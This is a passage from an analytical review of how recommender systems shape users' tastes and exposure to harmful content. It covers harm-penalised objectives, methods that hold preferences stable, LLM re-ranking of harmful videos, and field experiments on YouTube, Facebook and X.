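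The penalty can change which list scores higher when recommendations affect users' tastes. Suppose users accept one list 80 per cent of the time and another 75 per cent of the time. If half of organic choices are harmful in both cases, the first list leads to more clicks and less harm. But if the second list gradually changes users' tastes so that only a fifth of their organic choices are harmful, users make harmful choices 5 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent under the first list. The second list then has the higher objective whenever λ is above 1.

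### Why repeated adjustment can fail

An engineer might try to account for changing tastes by finding the best list for the user's current tastes, waiting for those tastes to settle, and then repeating both steps. Chee and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that this procedure can end up arbitrarily far from the best policy.

A small example, not from the paper, shows how a penalty on harm can go wrong. Each film in a catalogue is described by two features, comedy and violence. The catalogue has a comedy (2, 0), a boxing film (0, 1) and a harmful street-fight film (0, 2). The user's inherent tastes are (0.4, 1.0). The platform can recommend only the comedy or the boxing film, one at a time. If the user rejects the recommendation, they pick from all three films with probabilities proportional to the films' weights. Let *c* = 3, *a* = 0.5 and κ = 0.25.

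The boxing film scores 1.0 at first and the comedy 0.8, so the platform recommends boxing. The table shows where the average step leads under each policy.

| Policy | Final tastes (comedy, violence) | Recommendations accepted | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always boxing | (0.19, 1.19) | 52% | 33% |
| Always comedy | (1.43, 0.36) | 85% | 1.4% |

Recommending comedy is much better on both measures, but the alternating procedure keeps recommending boxing, because boxing scores 1.19 and comedy only 0.39 once tastes have settled under the boxing policy. Raising λ wouldn't help, because the procedure holds tastes fixed each time it chooses a list, and by Theorem 1 the penalty then has no effect.

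The boxing film is harmless in itself, but it maintains a taste that the user satisfies elsewhere.

### Following the effect through the user's tastes

To find better policies, Chee and colleagues calculate how a small change in the recommendations would affect the objective once the user's tastes had settled. The change affects the objective directly, because the user is more likely to accept some films than others, and indirectly, by changing the user's tastes.

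The settled tastes, *ū*, satisfy an equation of the form

*ū* = G(policy, *ū*)

where G gives the tastes that would result from the policy and from the choices the user makes with tastes *ū*. Suppose that tastes are a single number and that showing slightly more comedy raises G by 0.02 directly. If each rise of 1 in *ū* raises G by a further 0.5, the total change in *ū* is 0.02 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.04, twice the direct effect. The extra change occurs because someone who has come to like comedy more also chooses it more often. With several features, the same calculation uses matrices:

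change in *ū* = (I − slope of G in *ū*)⁻¹ × (slope of G in the policy) × (change in the policy)

The algorithm adds the resulting change in the objective to the direct effect, adjusts the policy in the direction that raises the total most, and repeats. Like other gradient methods, it can stop at a policy that is better only than similar ones. It also requires good estimates of each user's inherent tastes and of how strongly content and the anchor pull on them, which would be hard for a platform to get.

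Chee and colleagues tested the method using MovieLens ratings and IMDB's content warnings, with 100 films and 100 users for each genre. They took the starting tastes and harm labels from this data, but simulated the users' reactions and changes in taste with their model. The table gives the results for action films. The static policy chooses films as if tastes were fixed. The last column, which is not in the paper, divides harmful choices by rejections. It is approximate because the figures are averages over users.

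| Policy | Recommendations accepted | Harmful choices | Harmful share of organic choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.7% | 16.2% | 32% |
| Static | 77.8% | 7.1% | 32% |
| Gradient | 81.0% | 5.5% | 29% |

The gradient method reduced harmful choices by 23 per cent compared with the static policy. Nearly two thirds of that reduction came from users accepting more recommendations, and the rest from their organic choices becoming less harmful. The static policy had already achieved most of the improvement over random choice without accounting for changes in taste.

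The paper's headline improvement of 77 per cent is the gradient method's gain over random choice for science fiction. It measures the whole objective, which includes clicks, so it isn't a 77 per cent reduction in harm.

The size of the penalty seems to have mattered little, since the chance of a harmful choice stayed stable when the researchers raised λ. In these simulations, then, users who accepted more recommendations also made fewer harmful choices, and a platform interested only in long-run clicks might have chosen similar films. The experiment is better evidence for planning around changes in taste than for the penalty.

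### A guarantee for users with almost no preferences

The gradient calculation assumes that tastes settle, and that they settle in one place. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which exactly one such point exists. In the June 2024 preprint, the features *v* of every item must satisfy

3‖*v*‖² + ‖*v*‖ × ‖*u*₀‖ < (*a*_N + κ) / (5 × items × features × *a*_H)

where ‖ ‖ denotes the length of a vector, and *a*_N and *a*_H are the pulls of harmless and harmful items. The proof uses the same expression.

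With the experiment's values, the right-hand side is about 0.0004, so ‖*v*‖ × ‖*u*₀‖, the largest score a film could have for a user with inherent tastes *u*₀, must be below 0.0004 for every film. The guarantee therefore covers only users who hardly care which film they see. With *c* = 3, their chance of accepting any single film must lie between 24.99 and 25.01 per cent.

Changing the units doesn't remove the problem. If engineers double all the item features and halve the user's numbers, the scores and the product of the two lengths stay the same. A larger catalogue makes the condition stricter, since ten times as many films would cut the limit to a tenth.

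The proof also assumes that harmful items pull at least as strongly as harmless ones, but in the experiment the pull was 0.25 for harmful films and 0.5 for harmless ones. Correcting for this lowers the limit to about 0.00013. Under random recommendations, users accepted 48.7 per cent of the time, so some scores must have been at least 1, thousands of times higher than either limit.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the paper's runs converged whether or not it held. But a single resting point isn't guaranteed in general. Suppose a platform always recommends one film whose only feature has a value of 3, while the other 99 films in the catalogue have a value of 0. The user's inherent taste is 0, *c* is 20, and every film has a pull of 0.5, with κ = 0.25. A user whose current taste is near zero ends up accepting the film about 8 per cent of the time, while one who already likes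 such films a lot ends up accepting it 95 per cent of the time. Both outcomes are stable under the same policy, so a gradient calculated at one is of little use for users at the other.

The example behind Theorem 3 cannot satisfy the condition of Theorem 2, although an appendix states that it can. The condition makes all films almost equally acceptable, so policies differ too little for one to be arbitrarily bad. The alternating procedure can still fail, but for users whose tastes are strong enough to fall outside the guarantee.

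### Keeping tastes where they started

In the comedy example, the better policy more than triples the user's taste for comedy and cuts their taste for violence by nearly two thirds. The objective doesn't penalise this shift, even though the user initially preferred boxing. A designer who objects to reshaping people's tastes could add a penalty for the shift itself, as Carroll and colleagues do, or choose items whose effects on tastes cancel out.

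*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* develops this second approach for users who drift toward what they like and away from what they dislike. Always showing the item closest to a user's tastes doesn't work, because those tastes gradually shift toward that item. Its method instead picks items at random, with probabilities chosen so that, on average, the direction of the user's tastes stays the same.

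Under this biased assimilation, recommending a mix of items adds η × Σ*p* to the user's tastes *p* on average, before rescaling. The matrix Σ is the average of *qq*ᵀ over the items' features *q*. Repeated recommendations turn *p* toward the leading eigenvector of Σ, which is the direction Σ stretches most. The designer therefore chooses the items' probabilities so that this direction matches the user's starting tastes.

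Suppose the user's tastes lie 10 degrees from a comedy on one side and 40 degrees from an action film on the other. The right mix is 74 per cent comedy and 26 per cent action. The comedy gets more recommendations because it is closer to the user's tastes and each showing pulls them sideways less. The average alignment between the user and the recommended films is about 0.93. If the platform showed only the comedy, the alignment would approach 1, but only because the user's tastes would shift by 10 degrees.

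The method needs suitable items. If the two films were each 50 degrees from the user's starting tastes, on opposite sides, an equal mix would stretch those tastes most at right angles to where they began, so the user would drift away from them. In general, the starting direction must lie between the directions of the available items, and the paper's performance guarantee also requires that no two items in the mix point in opposing directions. Removing harmful videos can make these conditions impossible to meet. If a user's taste for street fights is stronger than any remaining video can match, there may be no mix that keeps their tastes in place.

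The guarantee also requires that each recommendation affect the user less than the last, with a step size of η/(*t* + *s*) after *t* recommendations. (Here *s* is a constant, not a score.) If the steps stay the same size, tastes never settle, because every new item moves them again, although small steps can keep them close to the target most of the time. Under the paper's conditions, with high probability,

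1 − (alignment with the target)² ≤ 4e² × (*s* + 2) / (*s* + 1 + *t*)

The left-hand side is never more than 1, but the right-hand side stays above 1 until *t* is roughly 29 times *s*, so the bound gives no useful information about the earlier recommendations.

The platform also has to know the user's starting tastes. The paper shows that the platform can identify these tastes, at least among nearby possibilities, if it observes exact ratings and the recommended items cover every feature. Real clicks and ratings are noisy, and the paper leaves a method for handling that noise to future work. It also doesn't test the approach on real users.

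Even if this method worked perfectly, it would only prevent the recommender from strengthening harmful tastes. It wouldn't correct them, so someone who joined the platform with a strong liking for violence would keep it.

### Asking a language model which item is worse

Both approaches assume that the platform knows each item's relevant features, and the penalty also requires it to know which items are harmful. IMDB's warnings provided the information about harm for films, but newly uploaded videos have no such ratings. *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (Oak, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models without special training could move harmful items to the end of a list.

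They show the model the text of two items and ask which is more harmful, or whether neither is. An item gains a point each time the model picks it as more harmful, and the algorithm sorts the list from the lowest score to the highest. One version of the prompt gave no definition of harm, another described six categories of harm, and another gave examples of harmful content.

The researchers drew random lists of 20 from a collection of YouTube videos that people had labelled. They compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with two moderation classifiers, Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's Moderation API. The table shows some of their results, converted into the average position of the first harmful video, where later is better.

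| Harmful videos in the list | Original order | OpenAI's classifier | GPT-3.5 with examples | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.4 | 9.3 | 11.7 | 19 |
| 30% | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 15 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 11 |

GPT-3.5 did better than the classifier at every level but still left a lot of harmful content near the top. When 30 per cent of the videos were harmful, a viewer watching in order would reach a harmful one around the fifth video, whereas a perfect ranking would put 14 harmless videos first.

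Oak and colleagues also devised a score that runs from 0 for the worst possible order to 1 for the best and gives each position half the weight of the one before. With 30 per cent harmful videos, the score was 0.71 for the original order, 0.76 with OpenAI's classifier and 0.86 with GPT-3.5 and examples. A random order scores roughly the share of harmless items, so the score for the original order fell from 0.87 to 0.49 as the harmful share rose from 10 to 50 per cent. Although Oak and colleagues describe the score as comparable across lists with different amounts of harm, using it only to compare methods on lists with the same share is safer.

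The language model's advantage may come partly from the broad definition of harm. The categories include clickbait, celebrity gossip, gameplay and titles containing "top 10", while Perspective was built to detect toxic comments. On narrower datasets, the advantage mostly disappeared. For hate speech, the first harmful item appeared at position 13.9 with GPT-3.5 and 13.6 with OpenAI's classifier. For toxic comments, it appeared at position 8.7 at best with GPT-3.5, 10.0 with OpenAI's classifier and 13.4 with Perspective. The researchers suspect that Perspective's training data included those comments.

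The choice of language model mattered too. On the 30 per cent YouTube lists, the open model Mistral 7B scored 0.82 with examples. Llama 2 13B scored 0.68 with examples and 0.63 with the definition, both worse than leaving the list unchanged. These models are old by 2026 standards, so newer ones might do considerably better.

Comparing every pair also takes a lot of computation. A list of 20 items has 190 pairs, so asking about each pair in both orders takes 380 comparisons, and a list of 100 takes 9,900. A platform would probably have to store judgements of individual videos or re-rank only the last few candidates.

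### What re-ranking leaves in place

Re-ranking can lower a user's exposure to harmful content, and it need not reduce engagement. Kalimeris and colleagues report that engagement rose by as much as 2 per cent in a demotion experiment at Facebook. But Oak and colleagues tested re-ranking on fixed lists with no users, so their results don't show how it affects the feedback loop.

The two-video example suggests one way the loop could continue. Both videos in that example raise the user vector equally, so the vector would grow just as fast if a re-ranker hid every fight and showed only the nature film. With γ = 0.5 and β = 1, fights would fill 98 per cent of the feed if the platform turned the re-ranker off after about 53 steps. The user might also look for fights elsewhere, which is the harm that Chee and colleagues set out to measure.

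This outcome depends on a user who always leans further than the system predicts. For other users, re-ranking could have a lasting benefit, because it changes the reactions that the platform learns from. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) models how an intervention can affect later recommendations in this way. In the model, changing a recommendation policy has a cost *K*, which covers things like retraining and engineering work. If the current policy suits an estimated preference *m*₀ and new feedback points to *m*, the platform updates the policy only if

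h(1) − h(1 − (*m* − *m*₀)²) > *K*

where h converts the match between policy and preference into the platform's payoff. Small changes in the estimate therefore leave the policy as it was.

In the simplest case, where h(*x*) = *x*, a cost of 0.04 means that the platform updates its policy only if the estimate moves by more than 0.2. If the current policy suits an estimated taste for comedy of 0.5, and routine feedback raises the estimate to 0.6, the policy stays the same. If a temporary intervention shows users more comedy and their reactions raise the estimate to 0.75, the platform updates its policy and keeps recommending more comedy after the intervention ends. Temporarily demoting harmful videos could have a lasting effect in the same way, but so could temporarily promoting them. The threshold can also delay correction when users turn away from harmful content gradually, because the platform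 keeps its old policy until the estimate has moved far enough.

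## What do experiments and data from deployed platforms show?

Data from real platforms could show whether a recommender narrows what people see, whether their tastes change as a result, and whether they come to more harm. Most studies address only one of these questions, and their labels don't always make clear which. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) classifies 144 studies and uses "radicalisation" for any movement of items or individuals toward an extreme, so two studies that report it may have measured different things.

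### Facebook's demotion experiment

Kalimeris and colleagues tested demotion on a Facebook video recommender. A classifier estimated how likely each video was to contain borderline nudity, and videos above a threshold counted as problematic. The researchers looked for users whose exposure to these videos averaged over 25 per cent for a week. In the treatment group, the system then multiplied the scores of borderline videos by 0.1. The experiment lasted three weeks, with 37,000 users each in the treatment and control groups.

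Both groups saw about the same amount of borderline content at the start. The treated users then saw less than the control group, by a statistically significant margin that grew over time. Their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 per cent.

If a video's score works as its chance of appearing, as in the paper's model, this demotion would cut the borderline share of a feed from 25 per cent to about 3 per cent. For a treated user, that would have the same effect as removing nine in ten borderline videos from the platform. In the paper's simulations, such removal only delayed the rise of harmful content, so the user's feed could still be getting worse, but from a lower level.

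The gap between the groups could have widened even if the loop continued in both. Suppose borderline videos went from 25 to 50 per cent of the control group's feeds. The same growth in scores would take the treated group from 3 to 9 per cent, and the gap would widen from 22 to 41 points. The published chart shows only the difference between the groups, so readers can't tell from it whether the treated group's exposure rose, as in this example, or kept falling.

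The rise in interactions is hard to reconcile with the paper's model of users. In the two-video example, a user whose vector has reached 2 would like 87 per cent of the videos shown. If the system multiplied the fight's chance of appearing by 0.1, the user would see more nature films and like only 77 per cent. The Facebook users interacted more after the demotion, as one would expect if they had been watching borderline videos without much wanting them, like the guest with the potato chips. But people may also watch nudity and prefer not to comment on it in public, so interactions could rise even if the demotion showed users fewer of the videos they wanted. The paper gives no figures for watch time.

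The experiment can't show how these users came to see so much borderline content, because Kalimeris and colleagues randomised the demotion and not the recommendations that came before it. Some users may have gone looking for such videos. Facebook could have tested whether the loop was responsible by stopping the recommender from learning about some randomly chosen users and comparing their feeds with everyone else's. It could also have ended the demotion and continued to compare the feeds of the demotion and control groups. If the feeds had still differed, that would have meant that either the users or the system's estimates of them had changed.

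### How people reach extreme videos

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews several studies that used browsing records to examine how real people arrive at YouTube videos. In 2021, Hosseinmardi and colleagues tracked the browsing of a large representative sample and found that people often reached videos through links on other websites, not through YouTube's recommendations. How much radical content people watched depended on their preferences both on YouTube and elsewhere online.

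Chen and colleagues (2023) used browser plug-ins to study a national sample. According to Liu and colleagues, Chen's team found that people rarely watched alternative or extremist videos, and that those who did tended to subscribe to channels that carried such videos. These viewers were also more likely to hold attitudes of hostile sexism.

These records suggest that most views of extreme videos on YouTube don't follow a recommendation, at least since YouTube changed its recommender in 2019. That is evidence against the view that YouTube mainly leads ordinary viewers to extremism one recommendation at a time. But the records can't show what the same people would have watched without the recommender, and they may miss its role in first introducing people to a channel.

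An older study by Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2020) found more movement between channels. They collected more than 330,000 videos from 349 channels and traced nearly 6 million commenters. People who commented on milder fringe channels were more likely to comment later on more extreme "alt-right" channels. YouTube also recommended alt-right channels alongside the milder ones, but the researchers found no such recommendations from mainstream media channels. This resembles the bridge in the simulations of Kalimeris and colleagues, but the same pattern would appear if people whose views were already changing found the next channel for themselves.

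### What scripted accounts can test

Researchers can use automated accounts to control the viewing history exactly and see how the recommendations respond. *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon et al., 2023) used 100,000 of these accounts on YouTube. The researchers scored videos from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right) and had each account follow a trail of recommendations.

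On a scale from −1 to 1, the average score went from −0.75 to −0.79 along the trail for very left-wing accounts, and from 0.77 to 0.79 for very right-wing accounts. The recommendations were strongly one-sided from the start but became only slightly more extreme.

The scores came from the politics of the Twitter accounts that shared each video, and Liu and colleagues warn that this method may be unreliable where data are sparse. When they measured extremity from video transcripts instead, extreme videos led to slightly more moderate recommendations. They describe this as regression to the mean. Few videos are that extreme, so a system looking for similar ones will usually recommend something milder.

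Audits of YouTube's conspiracy video recommendations have produced mixed results. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* describes one study in which a program started from harmless topics, such as martial arts and tiny houses, and reached conspiracy theories by following recommendations. In another, accounts that watched conspiracy videos were recommended more of them. A third found that YouTube recommended fewer conspiracy videos over time, but that someone who started with one could still be recommended others.

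Accounts with no history can also misrepresent what real people see. *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* found that following recommendations from a World Health Organization video rarely led to anti-vaccine content. Real users who searched for anti-vaccine videos then got more pro-vaccine recommendations, and fewer irrelevant ones, than the automated methods had suggested. The researchers concluded that neither browsers with no history nor YouTube's programming interface, which supplies recommendations directly to software, can substitute for real users.

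Audits that use scripted accounts cannot show drift in users' tastes. The accounts have no tastes to change, and they choose videos by a script set in advance, so these audits test only how the system responds.

An audit may also exaggerate that response. Suppose a bot in the two-video example starts with a user vector of 0.3, always likes the fight and never likes the nature film. Its user vector reaches 2 after about 7 steps, compared with 53 for the drifting user with γ = 0.5. Fights then fill the feed even though nobody's tastes have changed. The TikTok accounts in the earlier cooking and betting experiments behaved much like this bot, since they watched every video on their topic.

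Brown and colleagues (2022) came closer to real use by asking people to log in to their own YouTube accounts. Participants then had to click the video at an assigned position in the list, such as the first, more than 20 times. Liu and colleagues report that the study found only a modest correlation between people's ideology and the slant of their recommendations. The recommendations reflected real viewing histories, but participants could not choose what to watch next, and the study could not show whether the videos had changed their minds.

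### Twenty-three minutes of slanted recommendations

To measure opinions, Liu and colleagues built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments, one on gun control and three on the minimum wage, with 8,883 participants in total. They avoided topics such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism for ethical reasons.

In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about their opinions and came back a week later to watch up to five videos. After each video, they chose the next from four recommendations. In the balanced version, two recommendations agreed with the video just watched and two disagreed. In the slanted version, three agreed and one disagreed. After the last video, participants answered the same questions again.

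Compared with the balanced version, the slanted one raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose to watch by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. In all groups, people chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than if they had chosen at random.

Opinions hardly changed. The researchers measured them on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and each experiment could reliably detect a shift of 0.02 to 0.04. The slanted version had a significant effect in only two cases, both in the third experiment. It moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right.

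The slanted version was a weaker treatment than it sounds. Its recommendations depended only on the last video watched, so the initial slant would soon fade for someone who chose at random. Their chance of choosing a video from the same side as the first would be 75 per cent at the first choice, then 62.5, 56 and 53 per cent. This averages about 12 points above an even split, which matches Liu and colleagues' figure for random choice. A recommender that learns a user vector keeps the slant for much longer. The experiment therefore tests whether one-sided recommendations change opinions, but it didn't include a system that learns about the user.

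In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed series of videos on the minimum wage. For some, the videos became steadily more extreme, and for others they stayed equally extreme. The escalation made no detectable difference to anyone's opinions, but moderates' opinions did depend on whether the series was liberal or conservative. This suggests that the experiment could have detected an effect of escalation as large as the effect of the videos' political slant.

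The sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, compared with a median exposure of 101 seconds in the similar experiments Liu and colleagues reviewed. But Liu and colleagues don't rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or on a small number of susceptible people.

### Seven weeks with X's algorithm

The social network X lets users choose between a chronological feed, which shows posts from accounts they follow, and an algorithmic feed, which reorders those posts and adds others. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. The main sample had 4,965 people, of whom 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the algorithmic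 one.

The experiment therefore tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The table shows some of the results. Its last two columns give the difference, in percentage points, between users who switched feeds and users who didn't.

| Outcome | Stayed on the chronological feed | Switched to the algorithm | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | −1.6 |
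| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

In the table, all the effects of switching on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off were. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

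To see what the algorithm changed, Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see on the algorithmic and chronological feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological one. Liberal posts were more common on both, at 33 and 32 per cent. The feeds differed more in who wrote the posts. News organisations wrote 11.3 per cent of posts on the algorithmic feed and 26.7 per cent on the chronological one, while political activists wrote 27.3 and 21.5 per cent.

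The amount of conservative content doesn't fully explain who changed their minds. Among Democrats, the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent, but their opinions hardly changed. The shift in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents, although the algorithm raised their share only from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent. This fits models in which people respond most to content that matches their existing tastes, though the researchers caution that the sample was too small to compare such groups reliably.

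This study is good evidence that a deployed recommender can change people's opinions, but weaker evidence of amplification, because the algorithm favoured conservative posts for both political groups. A feed that did the same for everybody without learning anything about its users might have had a similar effect. The study also covers only one platform in one year, and it concerns political opinions, which aren't harmful content.

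### Did the effects reverse?

Switching the algorithm on moved users' political opinions to the right, but Gauthier and colleagues found no evidence that switching it off moved them back. On a measure combining all the political questions, switching on moved users 0.12 standard deviations to the right, and switching off moved them 0.02 standard deviations, also to the right. The reported p-value implies a 95 per cent interval of about −0.03 to 0.06 for the second figure, so a reversal even a third as large as the first effect is unlikely.

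However, the two results come from different people, since nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. Those who already used the chronological feed had chosen it, because the algorithm is the default. They were slightly older and more likely to have a college degree, and more of them used X for serious news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but the researchers can't rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger wish for control.

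The researchers' preferred explanation is that users keep following the accounts the algorithm introduced to them. Participants who switched the algorithm on followed more conservative accounts, especially those of activists. If these participants had seen a chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than for users who had never switched, an increase of 60 per cent. A chronological feed doesn't rank posts by predicted interest, so this difference must come largely from whom the users follow.

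In the models discussed so far, a recommender's past influence persists in the user's tastes and in the user vector. On X, it also persists in the list of accounts the user follows. Even if the system deleted everything it had learned about the user, it would still show posts from those accounts.

The finding from YouTube browsing records that viewers of extreme videos are mostly subscribers doesn't explain how they came to subscribe. Suppose a recommendation introduces somebody to a channel, and they subscribe and watch 50 more of its videos from their subscriptions. A count of clicks would attribute only one of the 51 views to the recommender, although the person might not have watched any of them without it.

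Persistence might also explain an earlier result from Meta's platforms. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users saw different political content and used the platforms less, but their attitudes did not detectably change. The experiment tested only switching the algorithmic feed off, and on X, switching it off had no effect either. By contrast, Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people became less polarised after deactivating Facebook, which removed the accounts they followed along with the algorithm.

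Reordering posts can have an effect even when people follow the same accounts. In another independent experiment on X, researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility toward the opposing party up or down the feed. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this changed how people felt about that party. Such posts are closer to harmful content than conservative posts in general, but here too the researchers set the ranking themselves, so the result doesn't show that X's own system would have learned to promote them.

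### What short experiments can miss

An effect too small to detect after one session could become large if it accumulated. Suppose each daily session moves someone's opinion by 0.001 on the scale that Liu and colleagues used. Their experiments could only detect shifts of at least 0.02, so they would have missed this. If nothing pulled the opinion back, it would move by 0.365 in a year, more than a third of the scale. If an anchor removed 5 per cent of the accumulated shift each day, the opinion would never move by more than 0.02. A single session would look the same in both cases, but measuring the same people repeatedly over months could distinguish them.

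Averages can also hide a large effect on a few people. If one person in a hundred moved by 0.5 and nobody else moved, the average would change by only 0.005. Liu and colleagues found no differences by age, education, political interest or use of YouTube, but they report difficulty recruiting enough people for experiments this long. Smaller effects may therefore be very hard to detect this way.

Another problem is that people in an experiment can affect one another. Pappalardo and colleagues note that recommendations to one group also influence the other through the first group's choices. If treated users like and share a violent video, it may become popular enough to reach the control group, which would make the measured difference too small. This hardly matters when a few thousand people take part on a platform with millions of users. But an experiment that small can't show what happens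 when everybody's feed changes at once and people start making different videos in response.

A change in what people click on isn't enough to show that their tastes have drifted, because the videos they are offered have changed too. Liu and colleagues found large changes in viewing with almost no change in opinion. A platform could measure tastes separately by occasionally offering the same random selection of videos to users of different recommenders and comparing what they choose. Surveys can measure opinions, but people may not be able to describe a gradual change in what they enjoy watching.

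### Evidence on harm

Few of these studies measure harm to people. The X experiment measured life satisfaction and found no significant effect of either switch. Meta's study of teenagers on Instagram examined body dissatisfaction but not its cause.

Estimates of how much harmful content platforms recommend vary with the method. Oak and colleagues cite reviews in which 8 to 10 per cent of recommendations posed detectable risks to users. In some of their own test lists, 30 per cent of the items were harmful, a share they took from surveys of users. Neither figure shows whether a person's exposure rises over time, or why.

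The most harmful content is the hardest to study experimentally. Researchers can't ethically show people months of self-harm videos to see whether their tastes change. Scripted accounts can watch such videos safely, but they have no tastes to change. A platform could instead reduce the exposure of randomly chosen users, as Facebook did with borderline nudity, and follow their tastes and wellbeing for a year. But the experiment on X shows that removing an influence may have little effect even when introducing it did, so if the users' tastes stayed the same, the recommender might still have helped to form them.
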